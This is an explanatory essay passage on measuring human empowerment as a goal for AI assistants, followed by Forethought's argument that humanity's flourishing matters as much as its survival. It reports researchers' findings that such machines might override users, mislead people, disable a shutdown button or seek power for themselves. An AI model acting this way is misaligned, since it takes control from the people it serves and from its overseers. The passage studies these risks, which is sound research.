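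If every action has only one possible outcome, the second term is zero and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states she can reach. Suppose Underhill, in the humanoids' care, could open every door in his house and so reach eight rooms. His empowerment would be log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Locked in one room, he would have log₂ 1 = 0 bits. He would also have zero if the humanoids took him round all eight rooms but ignored his wishes about where to go. Unreliable actions reduce empowerment. If each of two buttons produces its own result 90% of the time and the other button's result 10% of the time, they give about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if they always worked.

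### Assistants that clear the way

Du and colleagues trained assistants by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. They added the human's empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to the assistant's other rewards. In one test, a simulated person stood in the middle of a grid, shut in by four blocks too heavy for him to move. The assistant could move them but did not know which square he wanted to reach. To estimate his empowerment, it simulated 1,000 paths and took the logarithm of the number of different end states. Rival assistants tried to infer his goal from his movements.

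| Assistant | Person reached his goal | Average steps when he did |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Inferring the goal was faster when it worked. It failed when the assistant put a block on the square the person wanted. He then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new evidence.

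Twenty people also played Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, with a program sharing the controls. Calculating empowerment took too long, so Du and colleagues used how widely the craft's final position varied over ten random simulated flights as a proxy. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with an assistant trained with this proxy as a bonus reward, and 17% of the time with one trained without it. But when the bonus had too much weight, the assistant overrode the player and hovered, which makes sense because landing ends the flight and leaves the craft nowhere else to go.

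*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to larger settings, including the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. The researchers dropped the maximum from the formula and measured "effective empowerment", which is how much information a person's actual behaviour carries about later states. They proved that, over a long enough period, increasing effective empowerment also raises a guaranteed minimum for how well people achieve their goals on average. The proof assumes that people are equally likely to have any state as their goal, which is unrealistic because a cook is more likely to want soup in a bowl than on the floor.

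Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, brought the idea to language models that help people write computer programs. Their assistant should write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. They trained it in three steps:

1. Cut an existing program at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate how probable the text after the cut is.
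3. Train the assistant to write the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold, and then stop.

The first test used a larger language model to play the programmer on 554 competition problems. The simulated programmer solved 17.6% of them with help from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model trained this way, compared with 7.0% with the best rival assistant. Other pairings gained less. With a different model as the programmer and Qwen3-8B as the assistant, the figures were 21.8% and 19.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

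Eighteen people then compared the trained Llama assistant with an untrained version that could write only about 20 words or word fragments at a time. Fourteen of them (78%) said they would enjoy using the trained one more. It made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and people accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2%. This is good evidence for restraint in coding assistants but weaker evidence for empowerment, because the training doesn't measure what the programmer can do afterwards. It only rewards finishing predictable text, which includes a programmer's bad habits.

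The same mathematics can describe a machine's own power. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses it to measure how much language model agents influence their surroundings. Ellis and colleagues warn that training an assistant to empower *itself* would produce a power-seeking agent.

### Power as the ability to reach goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure whether people can reach goals, instead of how much information their actions carry. A goal is any set of states that a person might want, and the machine does not try to learn which goals she really has. It works roughly as follows:

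1. For each possible goal, the machine estimates the probability that she would reach it if she tried, allowing for her mistakes and other people's behaviour.
2. It squares these probabilities, adds them up and takes the logarithm to base 2. Two certain outcomes to choose from give log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes at ½ each, gives log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0.
3. It combines everyone's power so that losses to the least powerful count most. In the simplest version, a person with *b* bits adds −1/2^*b* to the total.
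4. It favours actions that raise the total over the long run, but does not always take the highest-scoring one, in case the measure has missed something important.

They tried this in a small grid where a locked door separated a person from a green square. The robot did not know that the person wanted to reach the square. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of his way. The test involved only one person and one door and did not compare the robot's method with any other, so it shows that the idea can work but not how well it would work elsewhere.

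### Options nobody wants

Economists had found the main problem with counting options long before anyone built such assistants. In 1990, Pattanaik and Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, considered three plausible rules for ranking sets of options by the freedom they offer:

1. All sets with a single option offer equal freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
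2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

Pattanaik and Xu proved that anyone who accepts all three rules must rank sets solely by the number of options. Under rule 1, a train alone and a blue car alone offer equal freedom. If a red car is added to both sets, rule 3 implies that a choice between a train and a car offers no more freedom than a choice between two colours of car. They found this result naive and suspected that the fault lay in rule 3, which ignores how similar the options are.

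Sen objected that counting options also ignores how good they are. By this measure, three journeys a traveller would hate give her as much freedom as three she would love. He suggested considering her preferences as well as her freedom. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* shows that a ranking combining the two is fully consistent only if she already prefers whichever set of options offers more freedom. In that case, the separate measure of freedom adds little.

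Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that worthless options can lead an assistant to withhold all useful help. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three moves. The assistant can either let her pursue the goals or block them and give her a board of seven switches that affect nothing she could want. With the board, she has eight choices at each move, since she can flip one switch or none, so the channel capacity over three moves is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. If she can pursue her goals instead, she can reach any of the four at any of three moments, or none at all, which makes 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises channel capacity therefore gives her the switches, and she has no chance of reaching any goal.

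Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids this only if the list of goals leaves the switches out. If every pattern of switches counts as a possible goal, the board again scores higher than real help, because three moves can produce 64 patterns, which gives log₂ 64 = 6 bits, while real help scores little more than 2. Someone has to tell a machine that counts states which differences matter because, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies.

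### Other people's options

Giving one person more power can leave another with less. Suppose a pension would let a widow leave her son's house, raising her power from 0 bits to 1 and reducing his from 4 bits to 3. Under the simplest version of Heitzig and Potham's formula, the total rises from −1.06 to −0.63, so the machine would give her the pension. But the same formula would also favour teaching a penniless burglar to open a rich man's safe, because it ignores who is entitled to what.

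The formula gives special protection to a person's last remaining choice. If two people have one bit each, the total is −½ − ½ = −1. Reducing one person's power to zero makes that person's share −1, and no gain to the other can lift the total above that. With three people the protection fails, since the machine would take one person's last choice if the other two each rose above 2 bits. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) shows that a stronger aversion to inequality protects the person against a larger group. Designers can therefore make someone's last choice much harder to outweigh, but for any setting a large enough crowd can still outweigh it, so the choice has what Kant called a price.

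Heitzig and Potham also acknowledge some worrying consequences. The machine might mislead people about how others will behave, if false beliefs would help them coordinate. It would probably let people pause it but disable a button that would destroy it, since losing its help would permanently reduce what they could do. The humanoids' central brain also resisted interference for people's own protection. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the machine for causing false beliefs, and expect it to follow social norms that help most people reach their goals. But they have not yet studied how people affect one another's power, as in the burglar's case.

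### Burdens and commitments

More options can also make it harder to get what one wants. Suppose a woman choosing from a menu of *k* items picks the one she wants with probability 7.4/(7.4 + *k* − 1). With six items she succeeds about 60% of the time, which gives her log₂ (6 × 0.6²), or about 1.1 bits of power. With fifty she succeeds 13% of the time and her power falls to about −0.2 bits. Heitzig and Potham's machine would therefore offer her six. A machine that maximised channel capacity would ignore her mistakes, score the fifty-item menu at 5.6 bits and keep adding items.

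It is uncertain how often having many options stops people from choosing. In an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000), shoppers were much less likely to buy jam when they could taste 24 kinds than when they could taste six. Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues (2010) reviewed 50 similar experiments and found almost no effect on average. Options can also burden people who never choose wrongly. Once a frail man's relatives know that he could move to a nursing home, he may have to justify staying in his own house. A machine that maximises options would record only a gain, because he can still stay.

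People who make commitments give up options on purpose. When Nadia settled at the hill clinic and raised a daughter there, she gave up other towns, other careers and most of her free evenings. A defender of the machine can reply that being able to commit is also an option, since nobody could marry without it. Heitzig and Potham's machine might ask her to confirm an irreversible order, but it would eventually obey, because refusing would put her goal out of reach. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow goals that cover a whole course of events, so a lifelong marriage could be one. But the marriage would be one goal among thousands, and the machine would still have a reason to keep the others within reach, perhaps by discouraging her from moving somewhere remote with her husband.

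Effective empowerment suits devoted people even less well. If Nadia goes to the clinic every morning without fail, anyone can predict what she will do, so her choice carries no information and her score is zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call maximising this information and pursuing a goal "opposite activities", because information requires some randomness and a person who knows what she wants has little reason to act randomly. A parent who reliably comes home to her child isn't powerless, but an assistant trained on this measure would have a reason to make her less predictable.

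### Choosing which options count

Allowing for people's mistakes takes some psychology but no theory of the good. Protecting the least powerful and penalising deception rely on ideas about fairness and honesty, which concern how to treat people more than what makes their lives go well. Leaving out worthless options, however, requires someone to decide what is worth wanting.

Heitzig and Potham hope to draw the possible goals from language models, which are trained on a great deal of writing about what people want. In 2026 they also suggested letting the machine learn which goals a person probably has and give those more weight. The more it learned, the closer it would come to a machine that satisfies preferences, and it would have the same problem with adaptation. If Kamala, the widow who expects poor health, never asks for a doctor, the machine might give health a weight of 5% and television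 95%, and make more channels available to her instead of a clinic.

Designers could instead write the list themselves, including health, friendship and a say in politics but not switches. That would be an objective list much like Nussbaum's, and it would raise the same argument as hers, which anyone relying on a formula may have hoped to avoid.

A list matters less if the machine does not maximise the score. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a check in which a company uses its records to compare how often users achieve what they were trying to do with how often they would by chance. They intend it as a measurement, not a training target. Heitzig and Potham mention using power as a constraint, so that a machine pursuing some other aim may not reduce what people can do. Sometimes, though, no available action would satisfy that constraint. Such a rule would have stopped the humanoids from removing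 Underhill's doorknobs, if opening his own doors was on the list. It would also give the machine no reason to pile up switches, because the machine would not be rewarded for adding options.

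## Humanity's survival or its flourishing

Tony Bland's body survived for almost four years after he lost consciousness permanently. Humanity could also survive without flourishing, and people who hope to influence the distant future have to decide whether to work on its survival or its flourishing. Many members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have concentrated on preventing human extinction. In August 2025, the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill, who helped to found the movement, published a series of essays called Better Futures with colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. Better Futures argues that humanity probably stands to lose more from a mediocre future than from an early end, and that improving the future deserves roughly as much priority as ensuring survival.

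### Surviving times flourishing

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) builds the argument on two numbers:

1. Extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. "Best feasible" means that things have only a one in 10,000 chance of going better.
2. *S* is the probability that nothing happens this century to lock in a future worth almost nothing. Extinction would do so, and so would a permanent takeover by an AI with worthless goals.
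3. *F* is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such a catastrophe, which is the average of everything that might then happen, weighted by probability.
4. A future after such a catastrophe adds almost nothing, so the expected value of the future is about *S* × *F*.

The model assumes that *F* is above zero and that nobody today can change the risk of catastrophe after 2100.

If someone removed the whole risk to survival, *S* would rise to 1 and the future would be worth *F* instead of *SF*, a gain of (1 − *S*)*F*. If someone instead made sure that a surviving humanity reached the best feasible future, *F* would rise to 1, a gain of *S*(1 − *F*). Dividing the gain from flourishing by the gain from survival gives

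*S*(1 − *F*) / ((1 − *S*)*F*)

In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) sets the chance of survival, *S*, at 0.8 and the value of the future if we survive, *F*, at 0.1 of the best feasible future. These figures are close to his own view. Guaranteeing survival would then gain 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Raising *F* to 1 would gain 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 72%, 36 times as much. Raising *F* from 0.1 to just 0.125 would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

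The ratio is above 1 whenever *S* is greater than *F*. The first four pairs of inputs in the table come from Forethought's essays, and the last three are further examples.

| *S* | *F* | Gain from solving survival | Gain from solving flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
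| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.045 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

Seth Herd argues that it is far too optimistic to treat survival as nearly assured, and that estimates of disaster below 10% do not stand up to close study. He was commenting on MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), the forum post that announced the series. He says that the longer people study how to control superhuman AI, the more pessimistic they become. Another commenter, Arepo, replied that people who reject the warnings have little reason to publicise their views. MacAskill already allows for a 20% risk in his figure of 0.8 for survival, and he accepts that his argument fails for anyone who thinks catastrophe very likely. But if *F* is 0.1, catastrophe would have to be more than 90% likely before survival became the bigger problem, so the argument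 depends more on whether *F* is that low.

Forethought adds that *F* may be even lower in the worlds that people save from catastrophe. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with *F* at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with *F* at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, *F* is 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the odds are 38 to 2 (a 95% chance) that the world is badly run, and the average falls to 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%.

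The two aims can also conflict. Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Against Maxipok* (2026) gives the example of an authoritarian world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0% but make all future civilisation 5% less valuable. If surviving civilisation would otherwise be worth *F*, the expected value of the future is 0.99*F* without the government and 0.95*F* with it, so following Maxipok would mean choosing the worse option. According to Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an exclusive focus on existential risk would make sense if likely futures were all either extremely good or close to worthless.

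### A narrow target

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) explain why they expect *F* to be low. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they like. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. They argue that even this future could contain a serious moral error that nobody living in it would notice. Its people might own digital minds and treat them as tools. Or they might give those minds the vote and soon be outnumbered, which would be a disaster if human values matter distinctively. They might settle only one solar system when billions of galaxies were within reach. They might also engineer their own preferences, or their children's, to be content with much less than they could have had.

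History gives this worry some support. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other grave wrongs, and that even the victims often did not see these as wrong. Today's world also looks deeply flawed from many moral perspectives, though for different reasons. Someone concerned about animals objects to factory farms, a religious conservative to the loss of faith, and a socialist to inequality.

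They illustrate the effect of a single flaw by treating the value of the future as a product of independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. If there are five factors and each takes a random value between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future with four factors at 0.9 and one at 0.1 scores only 0.07. The example illustrates the claim but is not evidence for it, because multiplying the factors already assumes that one low factor can make the total value low. The result also depends on the number of factors. With twenty, the average product would be about one in a million. The critique *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* makes a similar point, that hundreds of factors would make flourishing astronomically more important than survival.

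A flourishing future could be likely even if it is a narrow target. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of aeroplanes, which are common even though very few ways of shaping metal produce one, because people set out to build them. Future people might likewise work out what is best and aim for it. MacAskill doubts that they will. For example, a dictator who never died might learn what was good and not care, or might avoid anyone who could tell him.

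### Putting a number on the future

Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to compare the value of different futures in their model. A future is worth 0.1 if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. They admit that this definition makes their conclusion hard to accept. If common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.6, people should trade a guarantee of it for a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction. Anyone who would refuse that gamble on reflection values common-sense utopia at more than 0.6, and has less reason to think that *F* is low.

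Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that nearly every plausible theory of value is "fussy", meaning that it counts few futures as close to the best. They consider four kinds:

- **Value grows in proportion to resources.** About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible.
- **The value of the whole universe has a ceiling.** The universe is probably so large that humanity can change its total value only slightly. Over such a small range, value still grows almost in proportion to resources.
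- **Humanity's contribution has a ceiling, and the theory scores good and bad things separately.** One star system's worth of suffering could then cost a universe of happy civilisations more than half its value.
- **Humanity's contribution has a ceiling, and the theory subtracts bad from good before applying it.** This theory is easygoing. But if a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled a million galaxies of happiness, adding one happy star system would turn a worthless future into a nearly perfect one.

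They find the fourth kind implausible, though someone who would refuse the gamble may think the conclusions of the others are stranger.

The value of *F* also depends on one's theory of wellbeing. Suppose Maya and Viktor both give humanity a 0.8 chance of surviving, and expect that if it does, it will fill the future with blissful digital minds that learn nothing and have no friends. Maya is a hedonist and values this future at 0.9, so she gains 0.18 from solving survival and 0.08 from solving flourishing. Viktor is an objective-list theorist and values it at 0.05, so his gains are 0.01 and 0.76. They expect the same future, but survival is the bigger problem for Maya, while flourishing is 76 times bigger than survival for Viktor.

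Someone unsure which theory is right could average their verdicts, but the answer depends on how she converts one theory's units into another's. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two plans. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, with a 5% chance each of a near-best future and extinction. The bold plan has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The cautious plan wins easily if she gives the difference between extinction and the best future the same importance under every theory, but the bold plan does if she instead matches the theories in pairs, using judgments on which both theories in a pair seem to agree.

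In April 2026, Tremlett's *Better Futures Highlight Week* invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to question Moorhouse about the series. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warned that describing a good future's value as a fraction of the best possible one's can make it sound barren. A future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one might still contain far more joy and discovery than humanity has ever known. His warning is fair, but it also helps explain why people who picture such a future struggle to believe that so much is missing.

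### Viatopia

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill argues against choosing the best future now. Past utopias, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, often look dystopian to later readers, and he expects the same of any that people design today. He also thinks that solving the most urgent problems one at a time is not enough. When very advanced AI arrives, people may have to choose between speeding it up to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain time to think, and they will need some idea of the future they are aiming for.

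MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state of society from which people can steer towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Just as a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do can still get a good education, a society can seek things that would help it reach almost any goal, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, peace and a low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions for steering well: many futures stay open, people reflect on their values, better arguments tend to win, and nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. One version is the "long reflection", a period of safety in which humanity debates what a good life is before committing itself.

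This answers much of an objection from the April discussion. *No Easy Eutopia* compares reaching a near-best future to sailing to a remote island. A questioner replied that the ship will probably miss the island, so people would do better to improve the ship and look for better waters nearby. Viatopia is largely a plan for improving the ship, although MacAskill still judges the improvements by whether they help us reach a near-best future.

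Viatopia is also less neutral than it sounds, because someone has to decide which futures are worth keeping available. Few people would want to preserve the option of slavery, for example. Machines designed to maximise options faced the same problem. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* questions the assumption that people reach correct moral views by reflecting. Someone who believes that moral truth comes from revelation may think a long public debate would lead people away from it. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* argues that China, Russia and the United States might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on how humanity should make its decisions.

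### What anyone can do about it

A larger problem is not always a better one to work on, because progress may be slower or other people may already be solving it. MacAskill says the strongest argument against his view is low tractability, meaning that progress is difficult. He suggests working to prevent small groups from seizing power, to give AI good values that it can reflect on, and to settle rules for outer space and the rights of digital minds. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules for space or digital minds usually need governments to agree. Early efforts may also backfire. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that a space treaty signed now could prevent a better one that people might write later with more capable AI. Against such pessimism, MacAskill argues that AI safety looked just as hopeless a decade ago, before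 researchers and new organisations made progress possible.

Forethought guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two roughly cancel out. But with *S* at 0.65, *F* at 0.5 and the guesses least favourable to flourishing, an extra pound spent on it does about a fifth as much good as one spent on survival (1.9 × 10/100). With *S* at 0.99, *F* at 0.01 and the most favourable guesses, it does about 98,000 times as much (9,801 × 100/10). Such a wide range justifies finding out whether anything can be done to improve flourishing, but it is a poor basis for moving money away from pandemic preparedness.

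MacAskill expects survival to attract more attention anyway, because people badly want to live. Using the value the US government places on a life, he calculates that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. Rohin Shah replied to his forum post that people often neglect their own interests when foresight is needed, and spend more on local sports teams than on research into ageing. MacAskill answered that people care much more about not dying in the next ten years. David Mathers pointed out that a company can act rationally and still build dangerous AI if it expects that a rival would otherwise do so. People's desire to live may therefore protect them less than MacAskill hopes.

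### Futures worse than extinction

If *F* were negative, raising *S* would make things worse. One commenter, JackM, argued that promoting flourishing is therefore a safer aim than promoting survival. Ben West replied that it is hard to find actions that reliably lead to flourishing, and that preventing extinction often looks like one of the most reliable ways to help. Giving digital minds rights, for example, might not reliably lead to flourishing, because it might protect them from abuse but leave humans outnumbered and powerless. MacAskill agreed with JackM's main point and accepted that any particular attempt to improve the future might fail or do harm.

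In the April discussion, a questioner called James asked why the series assumed that the future would be good on balance. Moorhouse said that he and MacAskill had left out bad futures to keep the argument focused, and that they did not think such futures very unlikely or unimportant. But leaving them out affects the calculation. Suppose humanity survives and has a 90% chance of a future worth 0.2 and a 10% chance of one worth −1. Then *F* is 0.18 − 0.1 = 0.08. Preventing the terrible future would more than double *F*, to 0.18 if extinction replaced it and to 0.2 if the good future did. Someone who accepts these numbers should work on flourishing, but mainly by preventing cruelty and tyranny.

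### The people who would die

The authoritarian world government in *Against Maxipok* would remove a 1% risk of extinction. With about eight billion people alive, that risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The comparison between 0.99*F* and 0.95*F* leaves these deaths out because the model counts only the long-run future and treats extinction as the absence of value. Even if 80 million deaths make little difference to a total that could include trillions of future lives, as some utilitarians may say, the people who died would lose the rest of their lives and everything they had planned.

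MacAskill accepts that there are other reasons to prevent a catastrophe, such as special obligations to people alive today, which he says generally favour survival. He also says that the series covers only one part of ethics and that people should not maximise the good by every possible means. His model is therefore not enough to determine whether to accept the world government, which would also wrong the people it ruled.

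Extinction through a preventable disaster would wrong people who already exist and have a claim to protection. A future can be disappointing without wronging anyone. If humanity stays in one solar system and everyone there lives well, the people who never exist lose nothing, like the happier minds that might replace Nadia. But a future in which companies own and mistreat digital minds would have victims. Someone who gives these claims more weight than the total would still try to raise *F*, but would put protecting those minds well ahead of settling more galaxies.
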